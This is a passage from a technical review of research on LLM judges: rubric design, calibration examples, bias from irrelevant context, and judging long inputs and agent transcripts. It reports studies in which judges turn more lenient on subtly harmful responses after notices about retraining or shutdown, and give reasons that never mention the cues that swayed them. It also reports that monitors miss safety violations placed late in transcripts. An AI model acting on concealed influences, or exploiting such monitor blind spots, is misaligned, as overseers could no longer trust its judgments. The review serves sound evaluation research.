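| PReMISE, first version | 20.0 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, second version | 20.0 | 68.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 68.2% |

The largest difference is between two rubrics of the same length, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length because each method produced different criteria. Auto-Rubric's criteria were so specialised that, on one dataset, each applied to only 3% of requests on average. So fewer than one of its 20 criteria was relevant to a typical request, yet it still had the highest accuracy. Either the irrelevant criteria did little harm or the judges relied mostly on their own sense of quality.

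Experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also suggest that the content of a list matters more than its length. In one version of the IFEval revision experiment, the share of requirements met fell by 12.0 points when the judge saw none of them, but rose by 4.2 points when it saw 63% of them and by 4.8 points when it saw them all. More criteria helped because each was something the response had to do, though most of the benefit came from the first 63%.

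Stating requirements can also reduce false positives. On 166 answers from RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and the stated requirements. They averaged each one's effect over every order in which the three could be added to the prompt. The source accounted for the entire 32-point gain in recall. The requirements had the largest effect on false positives, removing 3.59 per error-free answer. The researchers chose this analysis after their original prediction had failed, so the estimate needs confirmation on new data.

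A taxonomy of 25 error types, by contrast, raised recall on IFEval by 7.7 points but raised the false alarm rate by 19 points, which lowers balanced accuracy by nearly 6 points. A list of possible errors gives the judge more to look for but, unlike a requirement, doesn't define what counts as an error. If the list includes word limits, for instance, a judge may flag the length of a response that had no limit.

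The two results come from different datasets and use different measures of false alarms, so they do not show that 25 entries are too many. To test the effect of length, a builder could compare one good rubric with two altered versions, one with criteria deleted at random and one padded with criteria that never apply. If accuracy falls when useful criteria are deleted but stays the same with the padding, there is no reason to shorten the rubric to make the judge more accurate.

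In another of the revision experiments, telling the judge what would count as acceptable cut its false alarm rate on requirements that the response had met from 55.3% to 40.5%, but the revised responses were no better overall.

### Examples with grades

Builders also lengthen prompts with calibration examples, which are graded responses meant to show the judge what a 4 or a 9 looks like. Lail and Markham tested this with GPT-5.4, which was right on 71.7% of RewardBench 2 items with one call and no example. Adding a good response to another request from the same category raised accuracy to 72.4%, and adding a bad one raised it to 73.8%.

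A good response from a different category also gave 72.4%, which suggests that any benefit from the example did not depend on choosing a similar one. Showing one good and one bad example gave about 73%, no better than one bad example alone. All these differences are small enough to be mostly noise.

The benefit of the bad example disappeared once the judge averaged eight scores. Accuracy was 81.7% with the example and 81.5% without it. Adding the example to the task-specific criterion was no better than using the criterion alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.6% with only the criterion and 82.6% with both. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.5% with only the criterion and 79.2% with both, the same as with neither.

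GPT-5.4 itself produced the grades in these examples, so they gave it no information about how strictly a person would grade. Examples graded by an expert could be more useful, especially when an organization's grading standard is unusual.

### All criteria in one call, or one call each

A builder with ten criteria can put them all in one prompt or ask about each separately. Separate calls should stop a high score on one criterion from influencing the others, and Li and colleagues found that they also let the judge report more problems. In role-play dialogues with up to 20 problems, a judge that applied the whole rubric in one call never reported more than about 15. Judging each part in its own call removed that limit, but the judge then reported one or two problems even when there were none. If every call did this, ten calls could report ten to twenty problems in a flawless response.

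Making a judge consider each criterion separately doesn't reliably improve comparisons between responses. Roy and colleagues had the judge score every criterion before giving its verdict, all in a single call. Averaged over the seven rubrics, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B and by 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but fell by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5. The two formats didn't always use the same number of pairs, so differences this small mean little.

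Separate calls also make it harder to handle criteria that depend on one another. Suppose one criterion requires two studies and another requires an accurate account of their methods. A response that cites no studies might pass the second because it describes no method wrongly. A judge given both criteria can recognize that the second doesn't apply.

Judging ten criteria in ten separate calls costs roughly as much as judging the whole rubric ten times, and averaging repeated judgments is already effective. Lail and Markham got about 70% of the benefit of eight calls from the first three. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same number of calls.

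For most uses, it is better to start with one prompt that contains all the criteria and run it about three times. A separate call for each criterion makes more sense for long outputs that may contain many faults, when missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. Before switching to separate calls, the builder should test them on responses known to be free of errors and count the false alarms.

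## Irrelevant text, stakes and other opinions

Besides the rubric, a judge's prompt may contain text that nobody meant to influence the verdict, such as an earlier grade, the name of the model that wrote the response or a notice about what the scores are for. Plainly irrelevant text seems to have little effect on average accuracy, at least when it is short. But text that hints at a verdict can shift many verdicts in the same direction, and the judge's written reasons seldom mention it.

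### Explanations that belong to another request

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on classifying users' requests as safe or unsafe. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were specialised safety classifiers. One test set, NovelPrompts, has 194 English requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2024, the training cutoff for many of the judges. In one, a user asks why people online keep writing "learn Chinese". The explanation supplied as context is that fans use the phrase to taunt athletes playing so badly that they may end up in a Chinese league.

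Each judge saw the requests alone, with the correct explanations, and with explanations shuffled between requests. The correct explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, while Qwen3's fell slightly.

Adding explanations of regional terms did not consistently help judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The judges probably knew most of the terms already, though Alloula and colleagues did not check this. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often on requests that contained rare words, which fits that interpretation.

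The shuffled explanations barely changed most judges' F1. This is good evidence that extra text doesn't always distract a judge, but the test was easy. The explanations were only a few sentences long, and a judge can easily ignore the definition of a word that isn't in the request. In the RAGTruth placebo experiment, the prompt presented a wrong document as the true source, and this did raise false positives.

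F1 can also stay stable when many verdicts change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges that read both text and images label how literally a sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket". The judges had instructions to ignore the attached picture. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. But agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7%, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

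The labels did not generally shift toward the meaning of the picture shown. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in that direction. Some of the instability comes from editing the prompt at all, since deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6% of the labels. Such changes could be tolerable for someone who needs only an average score, but not for someone who uses each label to block or release a message.

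### Judges that keep to their own standards

A judge that ignores irrelevant text may ignore relevant text too. In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, the judges that changed the most verdicts when given correct explanations also tended to change the most when given shuffled ones. Choosing a judge because it resists irrelevant text could therefore mean choosing one that makes little use of good context.

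The judges were especially unresponsive to instructions about what counts as unsafe. Removing the safety policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by at most about 0.02, so they were probably applying standards learned in training. Alloula and colleagues then tested two altered policies. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. The other was stricter and classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but only about 5% changed.

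The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with their training. Most of them scored above 95% when the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe. To see whether the word "unsafe" was the obstacle, Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same items into categories 1 and 2. The table shows average balanced accuracy on the multilingual set:

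| Policy | Requests, "safe" or "unsafe" | Requests, "1" or "2" | Responses, "safe" or "unsafe" | Responses, "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

When the policy changed, judges given neutral labels changed more than twice as many verdicts on requests as they did without them. The neutral labels restored all the accuracy lost on requests under the first altered policy. But accuracy on responses under the strict policy fell to about chance, so a judge that changes more verdicts does not always change the right ones.

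Some of this resistance may be deliberate, because a safety classifier that accepted any new definition of "unsafe" would be easy to disable. It is still a problem for builders whose policy differs from the usual one. They should test the judge on items where the two policies give different verdicts, because a judge that doesn't follow their policy can still score well on other items.

### Notices about what a verdict will cause

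Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become more lenient when told that their verdicts have consequences for the model being evaluated. They collected 1,520 responses to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one general benchmark, MT-Bench. The responses were good answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, openly harmful answers and refusals. Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one short notice, either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

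The clearest effect was on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. The table shows the share that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient here. The deployment notice produced the largest drop, 9.8 points, although Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make judges stricter because a harmful model would reach more people.

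The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the two safety benchmarks, but the averages in their detailed results are smaller, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons in those results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change. On MT-Bench, all three judges called refusals unsafe more often with a notice than without one.

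More lenient verdicts are also not always less accurate. Qwen wrongly flagged 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers without a notice, but only 7.3% with any of the three notices. The stakes may not explain the whole shift, because all three notices began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official evaluation, and the experiment had no neutral notice of similar length.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the R1 model's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the notice. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not expose the effect. However, the search may not have worked properly, because its list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

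Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that written reasons are unreliable in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They attached made-up labels to pairs of responses, then swapped the labels and ran the judges again. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 points more often when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950 than when the dates were reversed. It never mentioned the dates in its reasons. A recent date is at least weak evidence that a factual answer is current, but it is almost irrelevant to the quality of a story. On creative writing, the same swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

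### Opinions from other agents

When several AI agents discuss a question, the judge of the final answer may also see the discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated how the discussion can change the answer from how it can change the judge's rating of that answer.

An agent first answered a question alone, then read statements from six named people and answered again. Four small open-weight models took the agent's role, and the questions came from three benchmarks, 500 from each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported a particular false claim. The average was 14.2% when the agent answered again without seeing any opinions, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong. It rose to 39.7% when one of the six wrong people also had a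 title such as "team leader".

The judges then rated each revised answer from 1 to 5, once without the six statements and once with them. Because the answer stayed the same, any systematic difference came from the judge. Guerra and colleagues summarised each judge's reaction in one number, γ. In their model, seeing six correct people multiplies the odds of a higher rating by exp(γ), and seeing six wrong people divides them by the same factor.

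The judges reacted in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.637 for Mistral-7B, so six correct people multiplied its odds of a higher rating by about 1.9. For Gemma-2-9B, γ was −0.327, so they multiplied its odds by about 0.72. The values for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini were also negative (−0.096 and −0.172), and Qwen2.5-7B barely reacted. In an average over these judges, the positive and negative effects would mostly cancel out.

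The numbers don't show which judges became less accurate. If all six people are wrong, a higher rating could mean that the judge was misled by an answer that agreed with them, or that it rewarded an answer that resisted them. Guerra and colleagues did not separate these cases. Their model also has no term for a change that affects all ratings equally, such as a judge becoming harsher whenever it sees a discussion.

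The correct answer helps a struggling judge more than other agents' discussion does, because the agents may all have made the same mistake. Without help, the four open-weight judges gave known-correct answers an average score of 3.91 and known-wrong answers 2.32. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. As on HaluEval, the score for correct answers is inflated because they repeat the reference, but the lower score for wrong answers is a real improvement.

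### Earlier grades

An earlier score is an even more direct hint. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the judges in the prompt that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which they drew at random from below the pass mark of 4.0.

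Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. A small adjustment would be reasonable, because a real grade would be some evidence of quality and the judges weren't told that the earlier scores were random. But a judge that sees earlier scores can't give a builder an independent second opinion.

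Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier wrong label also made it less likely to correct the error. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave it 222 messages that an older system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt included no history, 23.0% when the prompt said only that this was a second attempt, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the old label.

### Whether hints do more harm than irrelevant text

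The results on those 222 messages are the best evidence that a hint does more harm than an irrelevant remark. With the same judge and items, only the version with the wrong label reduced the number of corrections. The comparison isn't perfect, because that version also contained other extra text.

Comparing the studies of shuffled explanations, stakes and peer opinions can't settle whether hints do more damage than irrelevant text, because the studies used different judges, tasks and measures (F1, the share of responses flagged and the odds of a higher rating). The effects of stakes and peer opinions also varied in direction. The evidence suggests that hints are more likely to shift verdicts systematically, but it doesn't show that every hint does more damage than every irrelevant addition. In the study by Omar and colleagues, irrelevant pictures changed a fifth of the labels, but this wasn't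 visible in the average.

Emotional tone may also matter when the text contains no hint. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated text to people's accounts of personal conflicts and asked models who was at fault. Neutral text moved GPT-4.1's probability of clearing the writer by 2.6 points on average, while negative text moved it by 11.9. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, the two figures were close, at 20.8 and 22.5. The models were judging people's conduct, so the result may not carry over to judging AI responses.

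Newer judges may be harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Several typed models sided with a response when told that most people preferred it, and as a group they were more biased than the LLM judges from 2026. Most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts that the typed models had been unsure about, so the risk is greatest on close calls.

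### What to remove and how to check

Telling a judge to ignore a hint works only some of the time. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested judges on pairs that came with claims about majority opinion. A warning raised accuracy from 90.2% to 95.8% for Gemma 4 26B, but only from 95.4% to 96.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning prevented the loss of accuracy on classified messages. On a scored summary, GPT-4.1 still lowered its score by 0.46 points with the warning, compared with 0.43 without it. Removing the material is safer:

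| Material in the prompt | What to do |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores and labels, attempt numbers | Remove |
| What will happen to the model as a result of the score | Remove |
| Names of authors or models, dates | Remove unless a criterion depends on them |
| Other graders' or agents' opinions | Remove the opinions and names, but keep checkable evidence such as test results |
| Definitions of terms the judge may not know | Keep |

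A builder can check the removal by putting the same item through the system twice, changing only the material that should disappear, such as an earlier score of 1 in one version and 5 in the other. If the removal works, the two finished prompts will be identical, character for character, so the check doesn't require running the judge. The comparison must include the system prompt, where Gupta and colleagues placed their notices.

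This check misses hints inside the response itself, such as an opening line that says "I have fixed the errors you found". To measure their effect, the builder can run the judge on the response with and without the line, and compare how often the verdict changes with how often it changes between identical reruns. For notes about a response's author, Lukassen and colleagues include a neutral control note saying that the author is a software engineer, which shows how much adding any note changes the verdict.

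Sometimes the judge needs the discussion, for instance to assess whether an agent responded properly to criticism. It should then rate the answer in two separate calls, first without the discussion and then with it. The builder should keep both ratings and compare them for each judge separately, because judges can react in opposite ways that cancel out in an average.

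## Long inputs

Some evaluators have to judge a long report or the full transcript of an agent's work, so their input stays long even after a builder removes every hint and irrelevant note. Extra length can make a language model worse at solving problems even when nothing in the added text is distracting. The evidence about judging is less clear. In the best-known study, judges did no better than chance on inputs of about 4,000 tokens or more, but many of the lost points probably came from missing or unreadable verdicts. A newer judge shows no visible decline on the same benchmark.

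### Length without distraction

A longer input usually contains more irrelevant text, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or the irrelevant text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by splitting short problems into the facts and the question, then putting up to 30,000 tokens of filler (roughly 22,000 English words) between them. The problems came from tests of arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). A fourth task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

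The filler was either essays or blank space. In a third version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not read it at all, which left only a gap in the numbering of positions. In a fourth, they put blank space before the facts, so that the facts and the question stayed together. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Sum of variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
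|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 96–97% | 86–88% | 63% | 57% |
| Essays in between | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Blank space in between | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Masked filler in between | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Blank space before the facts | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |

The masked version gives the strongest evidence, because the model read the same words as in the short problem and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Keeping the facts and question together reduced the performance drop from blank space by more than half on the variables task and by about 40% on HumanEval, but made no real difference on the other two tasks. Distance therefore explains part of the harm. Du and colleagues link this to earlier work which found that models rarely see such distances in training, so some of the apparent length effect may come from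 a mismatch between training and test inputs.

The "perfect retrieval" in the title was measured in a separate run, in which Llama was told to recite an MMLU problem. It copied the problem word for word in 97% of cases, with or without the essays. This shows that the model could find the facts on request, but not that it used them while solving the problem.

Blank space hurt larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o lost nothing on the variables task and at most 8.5 points elsewhere, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K by 6 to 9 points. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

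These experiments tested problem solving, and Du and colleagues ran each of them once. Judging is a different task, since a judge often needs only to compare two finished answers. The closest results on judging show smaller effects. Adding ten irrelevant documents lowered a judge's recall on RAGTruth by 5 points, and deleting unrelated turns from a user's history made little difference. Neither experiment used neutral filler, so neither isolates the effect of length.

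A judge of faithfulness also has to notice when a document doesn't contain something, and that may get harder in long inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with questions about details missing from a set of documents. At 32,000 tokens, the best model made up an answer 1.19% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could read that much made up answers more than 10% of the time. The longer inputs contained more documents, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers.

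### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges that read long documents. It has 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 sets of two to four responses to rank, across seven tasks: answering questions about documents, summarising, learning from examples in the prompt, handling unsafe requests, citing sources, coding and mathematics. Tang and colleagues often produced worse responses by damaging the input of the model that wrote them, for example by cutting off part of the document. They then used automatic measures, such as how much of its wording a summary shared with a reference, to decide which response was better.

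A pilot study tested four judges on two tasks, answering questions about a single document and reasoning over synthetic text. Each task had seven length bands up to 128,000 tokens, with 150 pairs per band. Below 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic-70B got nearly every document question right. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, since Qwen3-8B did about as well as judges with 70 billion parameters.

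Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task in the 128,000-token band. The only plausible explanation is that the program found no usable verdicts. A judge that guessed would get about 75 of the 150 pairs right, and a judge that chose the worse response every time would have to be able to tell which one was better.

### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

When Tang and colleagues read the judges' outputs, they found verdicts that broke the required format or ignored the document, and explanations that contradicted the verdict. They don't report how often each happened. Because unreadable verdicts count as wrong, a judge could score 40% by giving a readable verdict on every pair and getting most of them wrong, or by giving one on only 60% of pairs and getting two thirds of those right.

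The full benchmark also contradicts the idea of a general collapse at 4,000 tokens. Of the 12 judges that Tang and colleagues tested without extra training, nine scored above 50% at that length. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on pairs:

| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
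| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma 2's context window holds only about 8,000 tokens, so its zeros reflect that limit rather than bad judgment. Con-J's window holds 32,000 tokens, but its score was already far below chance at 16,000, so it must often have failed to give a readable verdict on inputs that fit.

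Gemini and Qwen2.5 did best on the longest inputs, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length rather than because length itself helped. Safety items make up about a quarter of the benchmark at 4,000 tokens and disappear above 16,000, and Gemini was right on only 37.9% of the safety pairs. Questions about a single document rise from 4% of items at 4,000 tokens to 45% at 128,000. A fair test of length would use the same pairs at every length and change only the amount of filler.

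Output limits can also produce missing verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable because its reasoning used up all 4,096 output tokens before it reached a verdict. Requiring a structured reply, with one field for the explanation and one for the verdict, reduced these failures to about zero and still let the judge reason first. However, the explanation in a structured reply can contradict the verdict.

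A builder who tests long inputs should record three figures for each length band:

| Figure | What to do if it is bad |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs rejected as too long | Use a judge with a larger window, or shorten the input |
| Share of replies with no readable verdict | Enforce the output format and raise the output limit |
| Accuracy on the remaining items | Change the judge, retrain it or shorten the input |

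A model's accuracy on the items it answers can be much higher than its overall score. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested typed decision models, which write no text, on a sample from Long-RewardBench. Two models with 32,000-token context windows scored about 46% overall but were right on 73.8% and 70.4% of the items they answered.

Rejecting inputs that are too long also biases the remaining sample toward shorter ones. *SWE-RM* (2025), a reward model for coding agents, gives no score to a transcript that exceeds its window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this ruled out correct solutions because the agent had taken many steps to reach them. Widening the window to 256,000 tokens substantially improved the selection of solutions but used more memory.

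### Why stretching the window was not enough

Tang and colleagues tried two standard ways of extending Con-J's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Both somewhat improved its verdicts on long inputs but significantly reduced its accuracy on RewardBench, where inputs are short.

The first method, YaRN, needs no training. Con-J, like many language models, marks each token's position by rotating its internal representation through an angle that grows with the position. YaRN compresses some of these angles so that positions up to 128,000 fall within the range covered in training. But the compression also applies to short inputs, so the model encodes the distances between their tokens slightly differently than it did in training.

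The second method fine-tuned the judge on preference data that Tang and colleagues had padded or cut to the target length. Padding teaches a judge to handle long inputs but gives it no practice in finding the passage that decides the verdict. Training on long inputs may also have made the judge lose some of what it had learned from short ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

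### Training on long inputs

LongRM, the remedy that Tang and colleagues propose, starts from the problem that even strong models judge long inputs unreliably, which makes them poor teachers. The training data therefore comes from judgments of short excerpts:

1. **Collect responses.** Weaker models answer questions about long documents, which gives a mixture of good and bad answers.
2. **Judge on the key passages.** A strong model sees only the chunks of the document that matter for the verdict and writes a judgment with an explanation.
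3. **Restore the length.** The discarded chunks go back in, up to 128,000 tokens, while the judgment stays the same.
4. **Fine-tune.** The judge learns to produce that judgment from the full document. Short preference data in the mix helps preserve its accuracy on short inputs.
5. **Train on contrasts.** The judge learns to prefer consistent judgments to inconsistent ones.

Step 3 is safe only if the discarded chunks could not have changed the verdict. If a discarded chunk supported a claim that the strong model had labeled unsupported, the judge would learn to reject a true claim.

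For step 5, several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The judgment that agrees best with the others becomes the good example, and two that agree poorly become the bad ones. The training then minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( (β / |J₊|) · log π(J₊) − (β / 2|J₋|) · [log π(J₋¹) + log π(J₋²)] − γ )

J₊ is the good judgment, J₋¹ and J₋² are the bad ones, and π(J) is the probability that the judge writes J after reading the question, the document and the responses. Dividing by the length |J| keeps long judgments from scoring lower just because they contain more words. The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely to write the good judgment than the bad ones, and γ sets how large the gap should be. Tang and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5. A judgment is "consistent" here if it agrees with other models' judgments, which is not quite the same as its explanation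 agreeing with its own verdict.

Training took at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 processors. The table shows the average score on Long-RewardBench, including the ranking items, and accuracy on the short inputs of RewardBench:

| Judge | Long: before | Long: after step 4 | Long: after step 5 | Short: before | Short: after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
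| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9 on the same benchmark, where Tang and colleagues give 37.5 as the score for chance. The trained Con-J seems to beat Gemini, but its lead comes entirely from the ranking items. Both judges score about 59% on pairs when the reported scores are weighted by the number of items in each task.

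The score expected from guessing is also uncertain. It is 37.5 if a ranking earns credit only when the whole order is right, which a guess achieves once in 24 tries with four responses. But the paper's appendix describes partial credit for each response in the right position, which would raise the average for guessing to about 43.4 on the whole benchmark, almost the same as the trained Con-J. The 59% on pairs is better evidence that the trained judge does more than guess.

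Most of Con-J's improvement probably came from giving usable verdicts again. With training, its accuracy on pairs stayed at 65.4% at 4,000 tokens but rose from 0.8% to 73.9% at 128,000. Selene is a more useful case because it scored above 50% in every band before training. Its average over the bands rose from 56.5% to 63.9%, mainly because of a 25-point gain at 128,000 tokens.

Tang and colleagues also trained two scalar reward models on the new data, but these improved by only about 2 points. The researchers suggest this was because the models were already accurate and the data set was small. Another likely reason is that scalar models always return a number, so there was no broken output format to repair.

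In one experiment, a model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, and the trained judge, Con-J, picked the better one. Training the model on the chosen answers improved its performance on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks. Training it directly on the original data set made its performance worse, and using a reward model for short inputs to pick the answers did not help.

### Newer judges on long documents

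*To Jev or Not to Jev*, from November 2026, reports results very different from those of 2025. In its sample, GPT-5.6 was right on about 81% of items in every length band up to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small decision model, was 78.0% accurate at 4,000 tokens, about the same as the LLM judges, but its accuracy had fallen by roughly 20 points at 8,000. At 64,000 it got four of nine items right, but nine items are too few to conclude much from.

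A sharp fall in accuracy after 4,000 tokens is therefore still a risk with small evaluators, but it is no longer typical of the strongest ones. Recent commercial models also differ from one another. On the items that Kev-4B could score, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus were 9 to 10 points more accurate than Kev-4B, and GPT-5.6 was about 19 points more accurate. The sample had only 243 items and none at 128,000 tokens, so the limit for GPT-5.6 is unknown.

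When the response itself is long, the effect on accuracy depends on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and found that longer outputs were not consistently harder to judge. On one dataset, some judges were more accurate on the longer outputs. On another, a collection of research reports, all four judges did better on fairly short outputs than on the shortest or the longest. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models do markedly worse on long responses than their overall scores suggest, and that they react differently to length and to where in the text an error occurs.

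### Agent transcripts

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on 1,171 pairs of agent transcripts, which contain the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the results. The best evaluator, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that read both transcripts at once, probably because their inputs were twice as long.

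The drop above 32,000 tokens is weaker evidence than it sounds. No single transcript in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, and the average in each category is below 7,000, so very few pairs can be that long. Sorting the same benchmark by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns in the transcript | LLM judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
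| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges were more accurate on the longest transcripts than on the shortest, while the scalar models were close to chance on the longest. Many of the shortest transcripts test whether an agent should have used a tool at all, which is hard for reasons unrelated to length.

Wang and colleagues found that the content of the transcripts also misled judges. The judges rewarded unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed command unchanged, and kept grading against the user's original request after the user had changed it. Some also missed a safety violation that came after many harmless turns. A monitor for dangerous actions therefore needs to be tested on transcripts in which the only violation comes late.

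Locating an error is harder than choosing the better transcript. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models label every step in 1,000 transcripts as helpful, neutral or harmful. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of transcripts. On the longest quarter of the transcripts, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for labelling steps and by 11 to 22 points for finding the first error. Gemini's accuracy stayed fairly stable only when it reasoned before answering.

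Some of that decline would occur even if length did no harm, because a longer transcript has more steps to choose from. Failed runs also tend to be longer and contain more mistakes. The same caution applies to the results of *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that made an agent fail. It picked the right step in 45.8% of transcripts with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. The second figure is low, but a random guess on those longer transcripts would be right at most 3% of the time.

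The density of a transcript may matter as much as its length. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents did worse when the answer was surrounded by dense tool output, even when the total length was the same. Removing repetitive logs could help more than removing an equal amount of ordinary conversation, though none of these studies tested this on judges.

Splitting a transcript into pieces may not help a judge, because a step can be wrong only in light of a much earlier event. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, the researchers explored many designs for a judge of transcripts with hundreds of steps and chose one that reads the whole transcript in a single request.

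Builders who compare transcripts should also check whether the judge simply prefers the longer one. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests this by adding useless steps to a correct transcript and measuring how often the judge prefers the padded version. The test needs no human labels because the original should win.

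## Matching the input to the evaluator's training

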